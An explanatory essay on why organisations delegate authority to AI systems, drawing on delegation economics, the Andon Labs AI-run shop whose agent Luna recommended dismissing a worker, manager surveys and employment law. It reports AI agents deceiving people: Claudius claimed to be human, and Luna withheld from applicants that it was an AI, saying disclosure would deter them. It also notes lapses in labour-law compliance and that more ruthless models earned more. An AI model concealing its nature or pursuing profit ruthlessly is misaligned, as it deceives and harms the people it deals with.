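# Would people give AI systems executive authority? The incentives, the misjudgements and the missing checks

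## What it means to give an AI system authority, and how the choice can go wrong

An AI system has executive authority when it can commit an organisation's money, staff or policy without asking someone first. Office software has mostly lacked that power. An accounting package, for example, works out what a company owes, and a person decides whether to pay. AI agents, which act through tools such as email, payments or code, make this division easy to drop, because an agent that can work out which invoice is due can often pay it too. Someone still has to give the agent permission to do so. Why a manager, a board or a public office would give that permission is largely a question about delegation, which means passing a decision to another person or to a system while usually staying answerable for it.

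Economists have studied delegation between people for decades, and much of their work applies when the subordinate is a machine. A manager who delegates to an AI may overestimate what it will save, underestimate the damage its errors will do, or rely on a human check that nobody performs. She may also judge all of this correctly and delegate anyway, because she gets credit for the saving while someone else bears the damage.

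### Four degrees of delegation

For example, a company with a dozen hotels needs 2,000 bath towels and has quotes from three suppliers. If the AI only advises, it compares the quotes on price, delivery time and past complaints, and the purchasing manager reads the comparison, chooses a supplier and places the order. If the AI proposes and a human signs off, the AI chooses the supplier and the quantity and drafts the order, but the order isn't placed until the manager approves it. Sign-off is the human approval that a decision needs before it takes effect.

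Beyond that point, the AI places orders itself. If it acts within limits, it may place any order below $5,000 with a supplier on an approved list. It refers larger orders to the manager, who also reviews completed orders at the end of the month. If it acts without review, it chooses any supplier and commits the money when towels run low, and nobody checks the order before or after it goes out.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents, traces scales of this sort to an older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has four levels, from pure assistance to "human-out-of-the-loop". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) has five, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant,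 approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs permission for an action. Of the five levels, this comes nearest to an AI acting within limits. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The four degrees in the towel example are coarser, and differ in whether a person still has to make the decision, approve it, deal with the exceptions, or do nothing.

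Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one may run unattended on a simple job. So when an organisation adopts a better AI, somebody still has to choose how much autonomy it gets.

On paper, executive authority starts where the AI acts within limits. In practice it can start at sign-off.

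### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, given by law, contract or office. Real authority is actual control over the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. In the paper's example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

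In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that choosing blind is worse than doing nothing. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, the subordinate has probability *e*, and each must spend effort to raise these odds. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because it is worth something to her and a project chosen blind could be disastrous.

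The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior knows the answer and *e* is the probability that he does. Suppose he knows the answer nine times in ten. If the superior does her own research on half the decisions, he controls 45% of them. If she has time to research only a tenth, he controls 81%. She has the same right to refuse in both cases, but when she hasn't researched a decision, she knows so little that approving is her best choice.

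Overload and urgency both produce this condition. As a superior takes on more subordinates, it becomes harder for her to attend to each one, so she investigates less and approves projects she would otherwise have rejected. When a decision is urgent, the delay from a long investigation would cancel the gain, so she investigates briefly or not at all.

A purchasing manager who gets ten AI-drafted orders a week can call the supplier about each one. If she gets three hundred, she clicks "approve" without checking. The procedure still records a human sign-off, but the AI is in effect doing the buying. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats this as a question of span of control, the limit on how much one manager can direct, and says it is crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

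An organisation could hand over a good deal of control without explicitly deciding to, because the loss can begin before an order reaches the manager for approval. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI. He argues that a system which draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. A manager choosing between three towel suppliers, for example, does not see a fourth that the system left out. Park adds that the vendor has already trained priorities into the system which the buyer can neither inspect nor renegotiate, so part of the control lies outside the organisation. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, uses what he calls a thought experiment to reach a related conclusion. He argues that people tend to agree with an AI anyway when they find its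 analysis credible, so it needs formal authority least where its analysis is strongest.

Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement similar to letting an AI act within limits. The subordinate starts a project without prior approval, and the superior evaluates it afterwards and can stop it at a cost. She steps in only when the loss from the project is bigger than that cost. If sending back the wrong towels costs $400 and keeping them loses $300, she keeps them, even if she finds the mistake in the month-end review.

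The theory needs some adjusting for software because it assumes the subordinate is a person with interests of his own, such as an easier job or a better career. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) proposes replacing those interests with misalignment and behavioural drift, since an AI may have dispositions that depart from what its principal wants even without personal interests of this kind. Overload also has a different effect when the subordinate is an AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects little interference works harder at finding good projects, and they conclude that the best-run firm always keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded. An AI system has no such effort to encourage, so a manager swamped by its proposals gives up control without gaining any extra initiative.

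### What authority does to the human's effort

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add an AI to the 1997 model. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, has a human employee and an AI, and must give one of them the final say. The AI finds the principal's best option with probability *E*, without effort, and otherwise recommends nothing. The employee has to work to find his own favourite option, and succeeds with probability *e*. His favourite gives the principal a fraction α of what she would get from her best option, and her best option gives him a fraction β of what he would get from his favourite.

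If the AI has the final say, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If he has the final say, his work always matters, though being able to fall back on the AI's suggestion when he finds nothing somewhat reduces his incentive to work. With the simplest form of effort costs, his effort is 1 − *E* under AI authority and 1 − *E*β under his own. If the AI succeeds 80% of the time and β is one half, his effort is 0.2 when the AI decides and 0.6 when he does. If the AI's success rate rises to 90%, these figures fall to 0.1 and 0.55. He works less as the AI improves, whoever is in charge, and his effort falls more when the AI is in charge. Athey and colleagues describe this by saying that people "fall asleep at the wheel".

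The principal has to weigh that loss against the AI's better choices. If *E* is at least as large as α, she should always let the AI decide, because the employee's aims are too far from hers for effort to make up the difference. If *E* is smaller than α, she can do better by leaving the human in charge. With α at 0.9 and the other numbers as before (an 80% success rate, β at one half), the principal gets 0.86 of the best possible result with the human in charge and about 0.84 with the AI in charge. In Miller's (2020) account of the work, Athey concludes that a firm may want to leave people in charge even where the AI makes the better decision, because authority makes them pay attention.

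A better AI can even leave the principal worse off. If α stays at 0.9 and the AI has the final say, an AI that succeeds half the time yields her 0.725, compared with 0.9 from a fully motivated employee with no AI. The AI has to succeed about 89% of the time for her to break even. These figures depend on the simple effort cost, but the mechanism would hold without it.

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types. A "replacement" AI makes the decisions, and improving it always benefits the firm. With an "augmentation" AI, the human decides and improvements still help. An "unreliable" AI also makes the decisions, but the firm limits its quality so that the human stays alert. An "antagonistic" AI leaves the decision to the human but makes recommendations he dislikes, so that he works to pre-empt them. Miller gives the example of a biased hiring manager who reads every application because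 he objects to the AI's unbiased ranking. Firms seem unlikely to ask for a less reliable product, but the cases show how much a firm's results can depend on whether the human stays attentive.

The model is limited by its assumption that the AI either gives the right answer or gives none, whereas a real system can give a wrong answer that looks just like a right one. An extension lets the AI sometimes recommend an inferior option, but nobody in the model checks its output for errors. Accounting for such checks requires adding another quantity to the calculation.

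### A rule for one delegated decision

The quantity is the catch rate, the share of a system's errors that human checking finds in time. With it, the value of delegating a decision comes to:

net gain per decision = saving − error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per error

The saving is what the organisation gains by having the AI do the work, after paying for the AI and any checking. The error rate is the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, and the loss is the damage an error does if nobody catches it.

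In an invented example, the hotel company's purchasing manager believes that the AI saves $40 an order and gets 1% of orders wrong, and that her staff catch 90% of the errors. An uncaught error costs $3,000. She therefore expects errors to cost 0.01 × 0.1 × $3,000, or $3 an order, which leaves a gain of $37. The AI actually saves $25 an order and gets 2% wrong, and the staff catch 40% of the errors. The expected cost of errors is 0.02 × 0.6 × $3,000, or $36 an order, so the company loses an average of $11 an order.

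Suppose somebody now corrects some of her beliefs and leaves the others alone.

| Beliefs corrected | Saving | Error rate | Catch rate | Net gain per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | 1% | 90% | +$37 |
| Error rate | $40 | 2% | 90% | +$34 |
| Saving | $25 | 1% | 90% | +$22 |
| Catch rate | $40 | 1% | 40% | +$22 |
| Saving and error rate | $25 | 2% | 90% | +$19 |
| Saving and catch rate | $25 | 1% | 40% | +$7 |
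| Error rate and catch rate | $40 | 2% | 40% | +$4 |
| All three | $25 | 2% | 40% | −$11 |

Delegation still looks profitable after correcting any one or two of her beliefs. An auditor who showed her that the AI makes twice as many errors as she thought, and that her staff miss most of them, would not have changed her decision. The damage comes largely from her mistakes multiplying each other. With twice as many errors and six times the share getting past her staff, the expected loss is twelve times as large. Whether two corrections would change her decision depends on the numbers. At $5,000 per error, correcting the error rate and the catch rate would be enough to make delegation look unprofitable.

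The average also doesn't show that losses are rare but large. One uncaught error wipes out the true saving on 120 orders. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes more generally that one bad failure can outweigh many small gains, and that organisations in high-stakes fields do not delegate on average beliefs alone. The manager might not discover the problem in a short trial. With the true values, 1.2% of orders have an uncaught error, so a trial of 50 orders has about a 55% chance of ending without a loss.

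### Why the catch rate is hard to keep up

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without looking for evidence against it, or despite such evidence. The term describes how a person treats the output, so the bias can be present even when the output is right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses "overreliance" for the failure that follows when a person accepts a wrong output.

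A person can also have good reasons to stop checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows that someone who knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are may still defer to it when she is more accurate, because the improvement isn't worth the effort of overriding it. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time if she worked a case through, and the AI is right 88% of the time. If a correct decision is worth $50 to her, working the case through gains her an average of $1. She accepts the AI's answer when avoiding the effort is worth more to her than that.

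Paying people to check an AI's work gets harder as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says that modern tools fail rarely but unpredictably, which makes it costly to motivate the people who oversee them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) adds that the cost rises this way under certain payment schemes. Suppose a checker gets a bonus for each error caught, and a careful check takes $2 worth of effort. If one order in a hundred is wrong, the bonus has to be at least $200 to make checking worthwhile. If one in a thousand is wrong, it has to be at least $2,000.

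A more accurate AI can lead to more uncaught errors if staff check its orders less carefully. If an AI gets 2% of orders wrong and staff catch 90% of the errors, 0.2% of all orders are uncaught errors. If the error rate falls to 0.5% but staff relax and catch only 40% of the errors, that share rises to 0.3%.

Having a person in the process does not guarantee that any particular share of errors will be caught. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, the person may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. Even experienced developers tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

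### Delegating with no mistake at all

Suppose the purchasing manager knows the true values: a $25 saving, a 2% error rate and a 40% catch rate. Her department gets credit for the whole saving but pays for only half of each loss, and the hotels that run out of towels bear the rest. On average, her department gains $7 an order ($25 − $18), while the company loses $11 ($25 − $36). She has made no mistake, so better data would not change her choice.

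*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds a full model on this structure and adds the effort of checking, which falls on the worker. The worker chooses whether to delegate and how hard to check. The institution sees only results, and puts its own weights on success, failure and the worker's effort. In the paper's default example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A worker of moderate speed who cannot spot any of the AI's errors raises his own payoff from 2.0 to 3.1 by delegating everything unchecked, because he saves himself the work, but the institution's payoff drops from 6.75 to 4.9. This result requires neither bias nor false belief. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work he delegates, so his best choice is normally to delegate all of it or none, and a small improvement in the AI can abruptly switch him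 from doing the job himself to delegating it.

The manager's sum must also include her private benefit, meaning what she personally gains from delegating, such as status, control or a bonus, apart from the organisation's gain.

manager's gain per decision = saving − her share of the expected loss + private benefit

Aghion and Tirole use the same idea for the subordinate who recommends a project, and count perks, new skills and the chance to show ability among the benefits. A manager's benefit might be a bonus tied to the number of processes she automates, or a reputation for being ahead of other departments. In the towel example, even if she bore the whole loss, she would choose the AI if the benefit was worth more than $11 an order to her. The term can also be negative, because a manager whose standing rests on the decisions she makes loses something by handing them over. She may then turn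 down an AI that would save her employer money.

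## A San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent, and AI decisions about staff elsewhere

Since the spring of 2026, an AI agent called Luna has been buying stock for Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Luna also sets the prices and picks the staff. It runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The shop belongs to Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded the startup in 2023. In August 2026 it announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first such decision by an AI boss that it knew of.

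### The vending business that came first

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic let Claude run a vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, lost money. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic then gave Claudius newer models, revised instructions and better tools, and reports that the business became more successful. The agent got much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith. The Next Web reports that loss-making weeks became rare, but that Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who had a similar machine, manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run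 Store* (2026). An agent's error rate therefore depends partly on who is dealing with it, so a trial among friendly colleagues can make the rate look lower than it will be in public.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the lab's vending agents made a meaningful profit, even though people stepped in regularly. The researchers behind the first phase still thought AI middle managers were plausible because, as Perrigo quotes them in TIME, an AI "will just have to be competitive with human performance at a lower cost". A company can check part of that claim by comparing wages with software fees in its own books. The cost of rare errors is harder to see, and a vending machine is too small for any single error to cost much.

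### What Luna received and what people kept

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the premises at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna also has email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. It designed the brand, chose the stock and opening hours, commissioned a muralist, signed up for waste collection and arranged an alarm system.

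Luna also handled hiring. It advertised the posts on Indeed and held about 20 interviews over Google Meet with its camera off, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The calls lasted five to 15 minutes, and some applicants received an offer after just one. Luna rejected computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. In a message quoted by The Next Web, it said that disclosing this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants".

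The lab is the legal employer of everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," the lab wrote when the shop opened, though Fortune (2026) notes that it added "For now." Petersson has said that the lab would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Software constantly checks Luna's actions against its instructions and alerts the lab's staff when Luna breaks a rule. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the lab sort out the worker's pay, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

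So Luna can make decisions about money on its own within limits, mainly the budget, but it can only propose dismissals for people to approve. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, reports that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Luna consults "the Board", its term for the people at the lab, when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot had the opposite impression, that Luna needs people to rubber-stamp any decision it makes. Even if he is right, that kind of approval would leave Luna in control of most of what it proposes.

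Luna's purchases suggest that people at the lab checked little in advance. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need on the shop floor. When it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront, it picked one in Afghanistan. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report from the shop's first weeks, describes candles of every shape, size and smell. These errors were cheap, and the budget limits how much Luna can lose by spending. It doesn't limit what a lawsuit from a worker or a customer could cost, which may be one reason the lab kept the employment contracts.

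Some of the trouble came from giving the shop's staff too little authority. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported in April that the goods had no price tags and the staff apparently didn't know the prices, so customers had to ask Luna by phone. The Next Web reports that two visitors from Boston tried to buy mugs in June, but Luna was offline and the employee wasn't authorised to take their money. They emailed Luna for about two weeks, some of their emails went unanswered, and the mugs arrived broken. Letting the employee take the payment would have prevented most of this.

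### The money

The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, which takes the figures from TIME. The German trade publication etailment puts revenue over about five months at $20,000 and the bill for Luna's use of Claude at the same amount. SFGate's reporter, whose account appeared in mid-September, saw a balance of about $60,000 on the shop's monitors.

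These figures can't include all of the shop's costs. If the balance fell by $39,000 while $20,000 came in, about $59,000 went out. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and Claude cost $20,000, which would leave less than $2,000 for the stock, the mural and several months of wages. Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of these bills from other funds, so the shop has lost more than the $39,000 fall in its balance.

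Luna's forecasts were too optimistic. In April it forecast a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought this was unlikely. Luna also calculated that the shop would break even at about $500 a day, but actual revenue has been nearer $130. Even $500 a day would bring in only about $15,000 a month. After $7,500 for rent and $4,000 for Claude, $3,500 would remain for stock and wages, less than the wages of two full-time shop workers in San Francisco.

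Claude costs $4,000 a month, or $48,000 a year, and a human manager in San Francisco would probably cost more. But the lab's staff also spend time watching Luna and repairing its mistakes. One of them, Leah Stamm, has served as its main human contact. A company that compared only the salary with the software bill would overestimate the saving, as the purchasing manager did.

### The dismissal, step by step

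Luna wrote an employee handbook after someone asked it whether the shop had basic rules. Under its attendance policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning. An employee who kept arriving late after that could lose hours or the job. The lab says the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. An agent like Luna works partly from stored notes, so a rule it doesn't look up has no effect on what it does.

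One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, which reproduces many of the messages, describes a Sunday when the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. On another day the employee said they would arrive at 10:45. Luna replied that this was "no problem at all" and that the first hour was always quiet. The employee clocked in at 11:08. TechFeed, summarising a report by The Decoder, says Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

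According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, staff at the lab eventually intervened, telling Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning. It argued against dismissal because there was "no prior formal step on file", but offered to go further if the lab thought it was underweighting a reason to do so.

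The lab then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna went back over the record, concluded that the warnings had not worked, and recommended letting the employee go. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised that it was best to do this in a conversation, so a human had to break the news, as Pirate Wires (2026) reports.

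There were other complaints besides lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed, then withdrew permission, and the employee bought them anyway. Later the employee left the shop when nobody else was on duty. Luna sent a message that began "STOP, please do not leave", and reported to the Board that the incident reinforced "the separation already greenlit", so the lab had evidently approved the dismissal by then.

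Press accounts disagree on whether Luna gave any warnings of its own. The Next Web reports that it had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports much the same. Luna's message about having no formal step on file contradicts both and is better evidence than a retelling. etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* also reports that Luna first recommended a warning and agreed to dismissal only after more prompting.

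### Who decided

The lab had formal authority throughout, since it employed the worker. It also had most of the real authority over the dismissal, because its staff had information that Luna lacked. They remembered the handbook when Luna did not, chose when to raise the matter, and supplied the fact that turned a warning into a dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the people who started the project seem to have led Luna to the decision.

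Andon Labs concedes it had to remind Luna to act, but still considers the result informative because it hadn't been sure current models would make such a decision. It replayed the scenario on seven models and reports that the most advanced ones made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated more. This makes it less likely that the decision was a quirk of Claude Opus 4.8, the model Luna was running on. But the replay tests what a model recommends once somebody has asked about dismissal, and Luna had trouble raising that question unprompted. In July an employee warned of a half-hour delay but opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway reports that Luna, by then running on the newer Claude Fable 5, logged this as "no issue".

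Park worried that an AI would draw up the options and a manager would only choose among them. In this case, the AI manager's superiors raised the option of dismissal. Someone who wanted to get rid of a particular employee could do this deliberately, asking the agent leading questions until it recommended dismissal and then presenting the recommendation as impartial. Nothing suggests that Andon Labs did this, and by its account the dismissal followed a clear policy. Still, an AI's recommendation is poor evidence of independent judgement if the people who approve it also chose the questions.

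Before the lab intervened, Luna had more control than the dismissal itself suggests. It kept the employee in the job by excusing one late arrival after another, and nobody had to approve that. Sign-off applies only to what an agent proposes to do, so it cannot catch a failure to act. Petersson says that a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner. By his account, then, the lab's approval procedure could not detect the most serious mistake in the affair. According to Ynetnews, he said the lab had designed its oversight to show what the system could do, and did not want to steer it in real time.

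Luna was hastier about filling the vacancy. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. The lab titled its post about the episode "AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire".

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the baristas pointed out that they would probably explode. By then Mona had already paid for the eggs. Willison (2026) describes a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", where the baristas show customers the strangest things Mona has bought. Fortune reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection. In San Francisco, according to etailment, the lab had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the workers themselves watched out for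 it.

### What the workers, the founders and the critics make of it

The workers mostly complain that Luna is incompetent. One of them told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had," and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal didn't upset him, because he had found the colleague unreliable and odd to work with. He was more bothered that Luna couldn't run the shop at a profit.

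A clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in an article that Slashdot quotes, that he felt he was more or less "running the store, and then there's an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because going would leave the sales floor empty. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. He still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when people need time off. He has some authority of his own because he is in the room and Luna depends on him for anything physical.

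Ynetnews reports that workers called having an algorithm as a boss "nauseating" and "disgusting", but it doesn't name the workers or give a source for the quotes. The friendlier accounts come from people who spoke to reporters directly. But those people have guaranteed pay and a human employer behind the AI, so their accounts are weak evidence of how workers without that protection would feel.

The founders present the shop as research. Backlund told Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) that they want to see how AI models behave in situations that will become common. They told Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) that they have no plans for a chain of AI-run shops and believe this future is coming regardless. Petersson expects AI to run companies completely and to employ people, but he also worries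 about it. He told Inc. that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that an AI boss with the power to fire could then help create a future that humans don't want to live in. According to etailment, more ruthless models earned higher profits in the lab's tests. If that holds outside the tests, business owners who chose AI managers by profit would tend to pick the more ruthless ones.

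The lab also has a commercial interest in AI management. In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent that it says can run any company autonomously. *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, promises organisations without humans in the loop and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". Luna's dismissal decision passed through several humans, which does not fit that description well.

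Barmann sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup, though he concedes that it may be a sign of what ordinary businesses will do. SFGate's reporter thought the experiment was badly set up, because an AI that sells things nobody wants and needs people to approve its decisions cannot produce proper results. The post in Luna's name responds to the charge that the shop is a stunt by listing orders and schedule changes that Luna handled that week. A commenter had asked for logs showing which decisions came from people and which from the AI. Such logs would be better evidence than a list the agent wrote itself.

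Publicity and research can both explain why the lab gave Luna so much authority. According to The Next Web, Andon Labs never expected the shop to make a profit. In return for the losses, it gets data, attention and a demonstration of its product, so handing over the shop could be sensible even if Luna runs it badly. An ordinary retailer would not get these benefits. The shop shows that an owner will give an AI a budget and the power to hire when losses are limited and failure is useful to the owner, but it doesn't show whether a firm that needs the profit would do the same.

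### Managers who ask AI about their staff

A few companies have named an AI system chief executive, but AI usually influences decisions about staff less visibly. For example, a manager asks a chatbot whether someone deserves a raise and then makes the decision in her own name. Fortune (2025), in an article on managers who ask AI whether to fire someone, observes that companies talk a great deal about how they want employees to use such tools, but far fewer have produced coherent training and guidelines.

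Resume Builder, a company that helps people apply for jobs, surveyed 1,342 managers in the United States in June 2025. About six in ten said they relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them. Of that group, 78% used it for decisions about raises, 77% for promotions, 66% for layoffs and 64% for dismissals. More than one in five often let the AI make the final decision without human input. Only about a third of those who managed people with AI had received formal training in doing so ethically.

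These numbers probably overstate the practice. Resume Builder used an online panel, whose members may use AI more than other managers do. The company also profits when worried job seekers look for help. And "using AI" on a dismissal can mean anything from tidying a letter's wording to asking who should go. The survey is still decent evidence that some managers let a chatbot decide, but it gives only a weak estimate of how many.

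In a larger survey for the OECD, published in 2025, Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu asked mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. At least one such tool was in use at 90% of firms in the United States, 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Much of this software is older and simpler than a chatbot, so the figures are weak evidence about AI agents. But 28% of the managers worried that it was unclear who would answer for a wrong decision, and 27% could not easily follow the software's reasoning. A manager who can't follow the reasoning is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

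Managers sometimes lose decisions to software without having chosen to hand them over. Amazon has tested software that reassigns warehouse workers, and some managers asked to have it switched off. In a letter that The Verge published in 2019, an Amazon lawyer wrote that an older system tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. At one warehouse in Baltimore, Amazon had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system, and that the company did not dismiss people without first giving them support and coaching.

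The right to override a dismissal is a weaker check than required sign-off, because the dismissal goes ahead if the supervisor does nothing. At Andon Market a person had to act before anyone lost a job, so the late employee was safe unless someone did. In the system that Amazon's lawyer described, the worker would have lost the job unless a supervisor stepped in. Two companies could both claim to have a human in the process and still give their staff very different protection.

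### What the law requires of the human

In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone without giving a reason, so it has had no general duty to let a person decide. Discrimination law still applies to decisions by software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which *From Hire to Fire* discusses, a man over 40 sued the maker of a hiring platform after he had sent more than a hundred applications and been rejected every time. The court let the claim go forward as a nationwide collective action. Such a suit can punish a discriminatory result, but it doesn't require a person to review each case before the software decides.

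California tried to add that requirement in 2025. State senator Jerry McNerney's "No Robo Bosses" bill would have required human oversight of promotions, demotions, discipline and dismissals, according to Fortune (2025). In the version that reached the governor, an employer could not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relied mainly on such a system had to have a human reviewer examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as a supervisor's evaluation or the personnel file. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that it imposed broad notice requirements on businesses that used even harmless tools. A California law of 30 September 2026 now prohibits dismissals by AI alone.

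The reviewer's duty to gather other information was the most useful part of the vetoed bill. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, such a duty makes the superior more likely to know the answer herself, which reduces the subordinate's control. A ban on dismissal by AI alone can achieve the same, but only if the person who approves a dismissal has looked into the case. If clicking "approve" were enough, a company could comply without changing its practice. Luna's recommendation would have met even the stricter standard, because the lab's staff knew more about the employee's record than Luna did.

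European law has dealt with this problem for longer. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a dismissal clearly does. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

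Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an employer can't escape the rule by adding a human who approves everything. The oversight has to be meaningful and come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the human part in the decisions was little more than symbolic and treated them as automated.

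The EU's Court of Justice went a step further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated credit scores, which banks used when deciding on loans. The court held that calculating the score can itself be the automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. This comes close to a legal test for real authority, because it depends on whose output settles the matter rather than on who formally decides. By the same reasoning, a vendor's ranking of employees could count as the decision if an employer dismisses whoever comes last.

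The Stockholm café falls under these rules, and its hiring may test them before a dismissal does. Fortune reports that Mona, the café's agent, autonomously posted the job advertisements, screened the applications, held the phone interviews and made the offers. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. If Mona rejected an applicant without any human involvement, Andon Labs would need to rely on one of the three exceptions. If it relied on the exception for contracts or for consent, the applicant could insist that a person look at the application.

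## AI systems named chief executive, director or minister

Since 2022, organisations in China, the Gulf, Kazakhstan and Albania have given AI systems titles usually held by senior leaders. The people who make these appointments may gain prestige, because the first appointment of its kind attracts news coverage. They may also gain power if they control what the system recommends. Both are private benefits, and the prestige is available even if the system decides nothing. How much authority the system receives depends on what it can decide and who can overrule it.

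### A chief executive in China and a board observer in Abu Dhabi

In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese online game developer, made a virtual executive named Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. NetDragon (2024) describes Tang Yu as an "AI analyst" that leads a team of AI employees. By the company's count, the team has processed over 300,000 approval forms and sent nearly 500,000 reminders and warnings. It also evaluates staff. Some of this work could involve executive authority, but an approval form may concern a day's leave or a large contract, so the count is a poor measure of what Tang Yu can commit the company to.

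According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), which draws on a Forbes report, Tang Yu supported decision-making, but human executives still made the major decisions. The same was true of Mika, a humanoid robot that the spirits company Dictador named its experimental chief executive in 2022. Tang Yu seems to have kept the title. Zonebourse, a French market-data site, still listed it as the subsidiary's chief executive in August 2026, though such profiles can easily be out of date.

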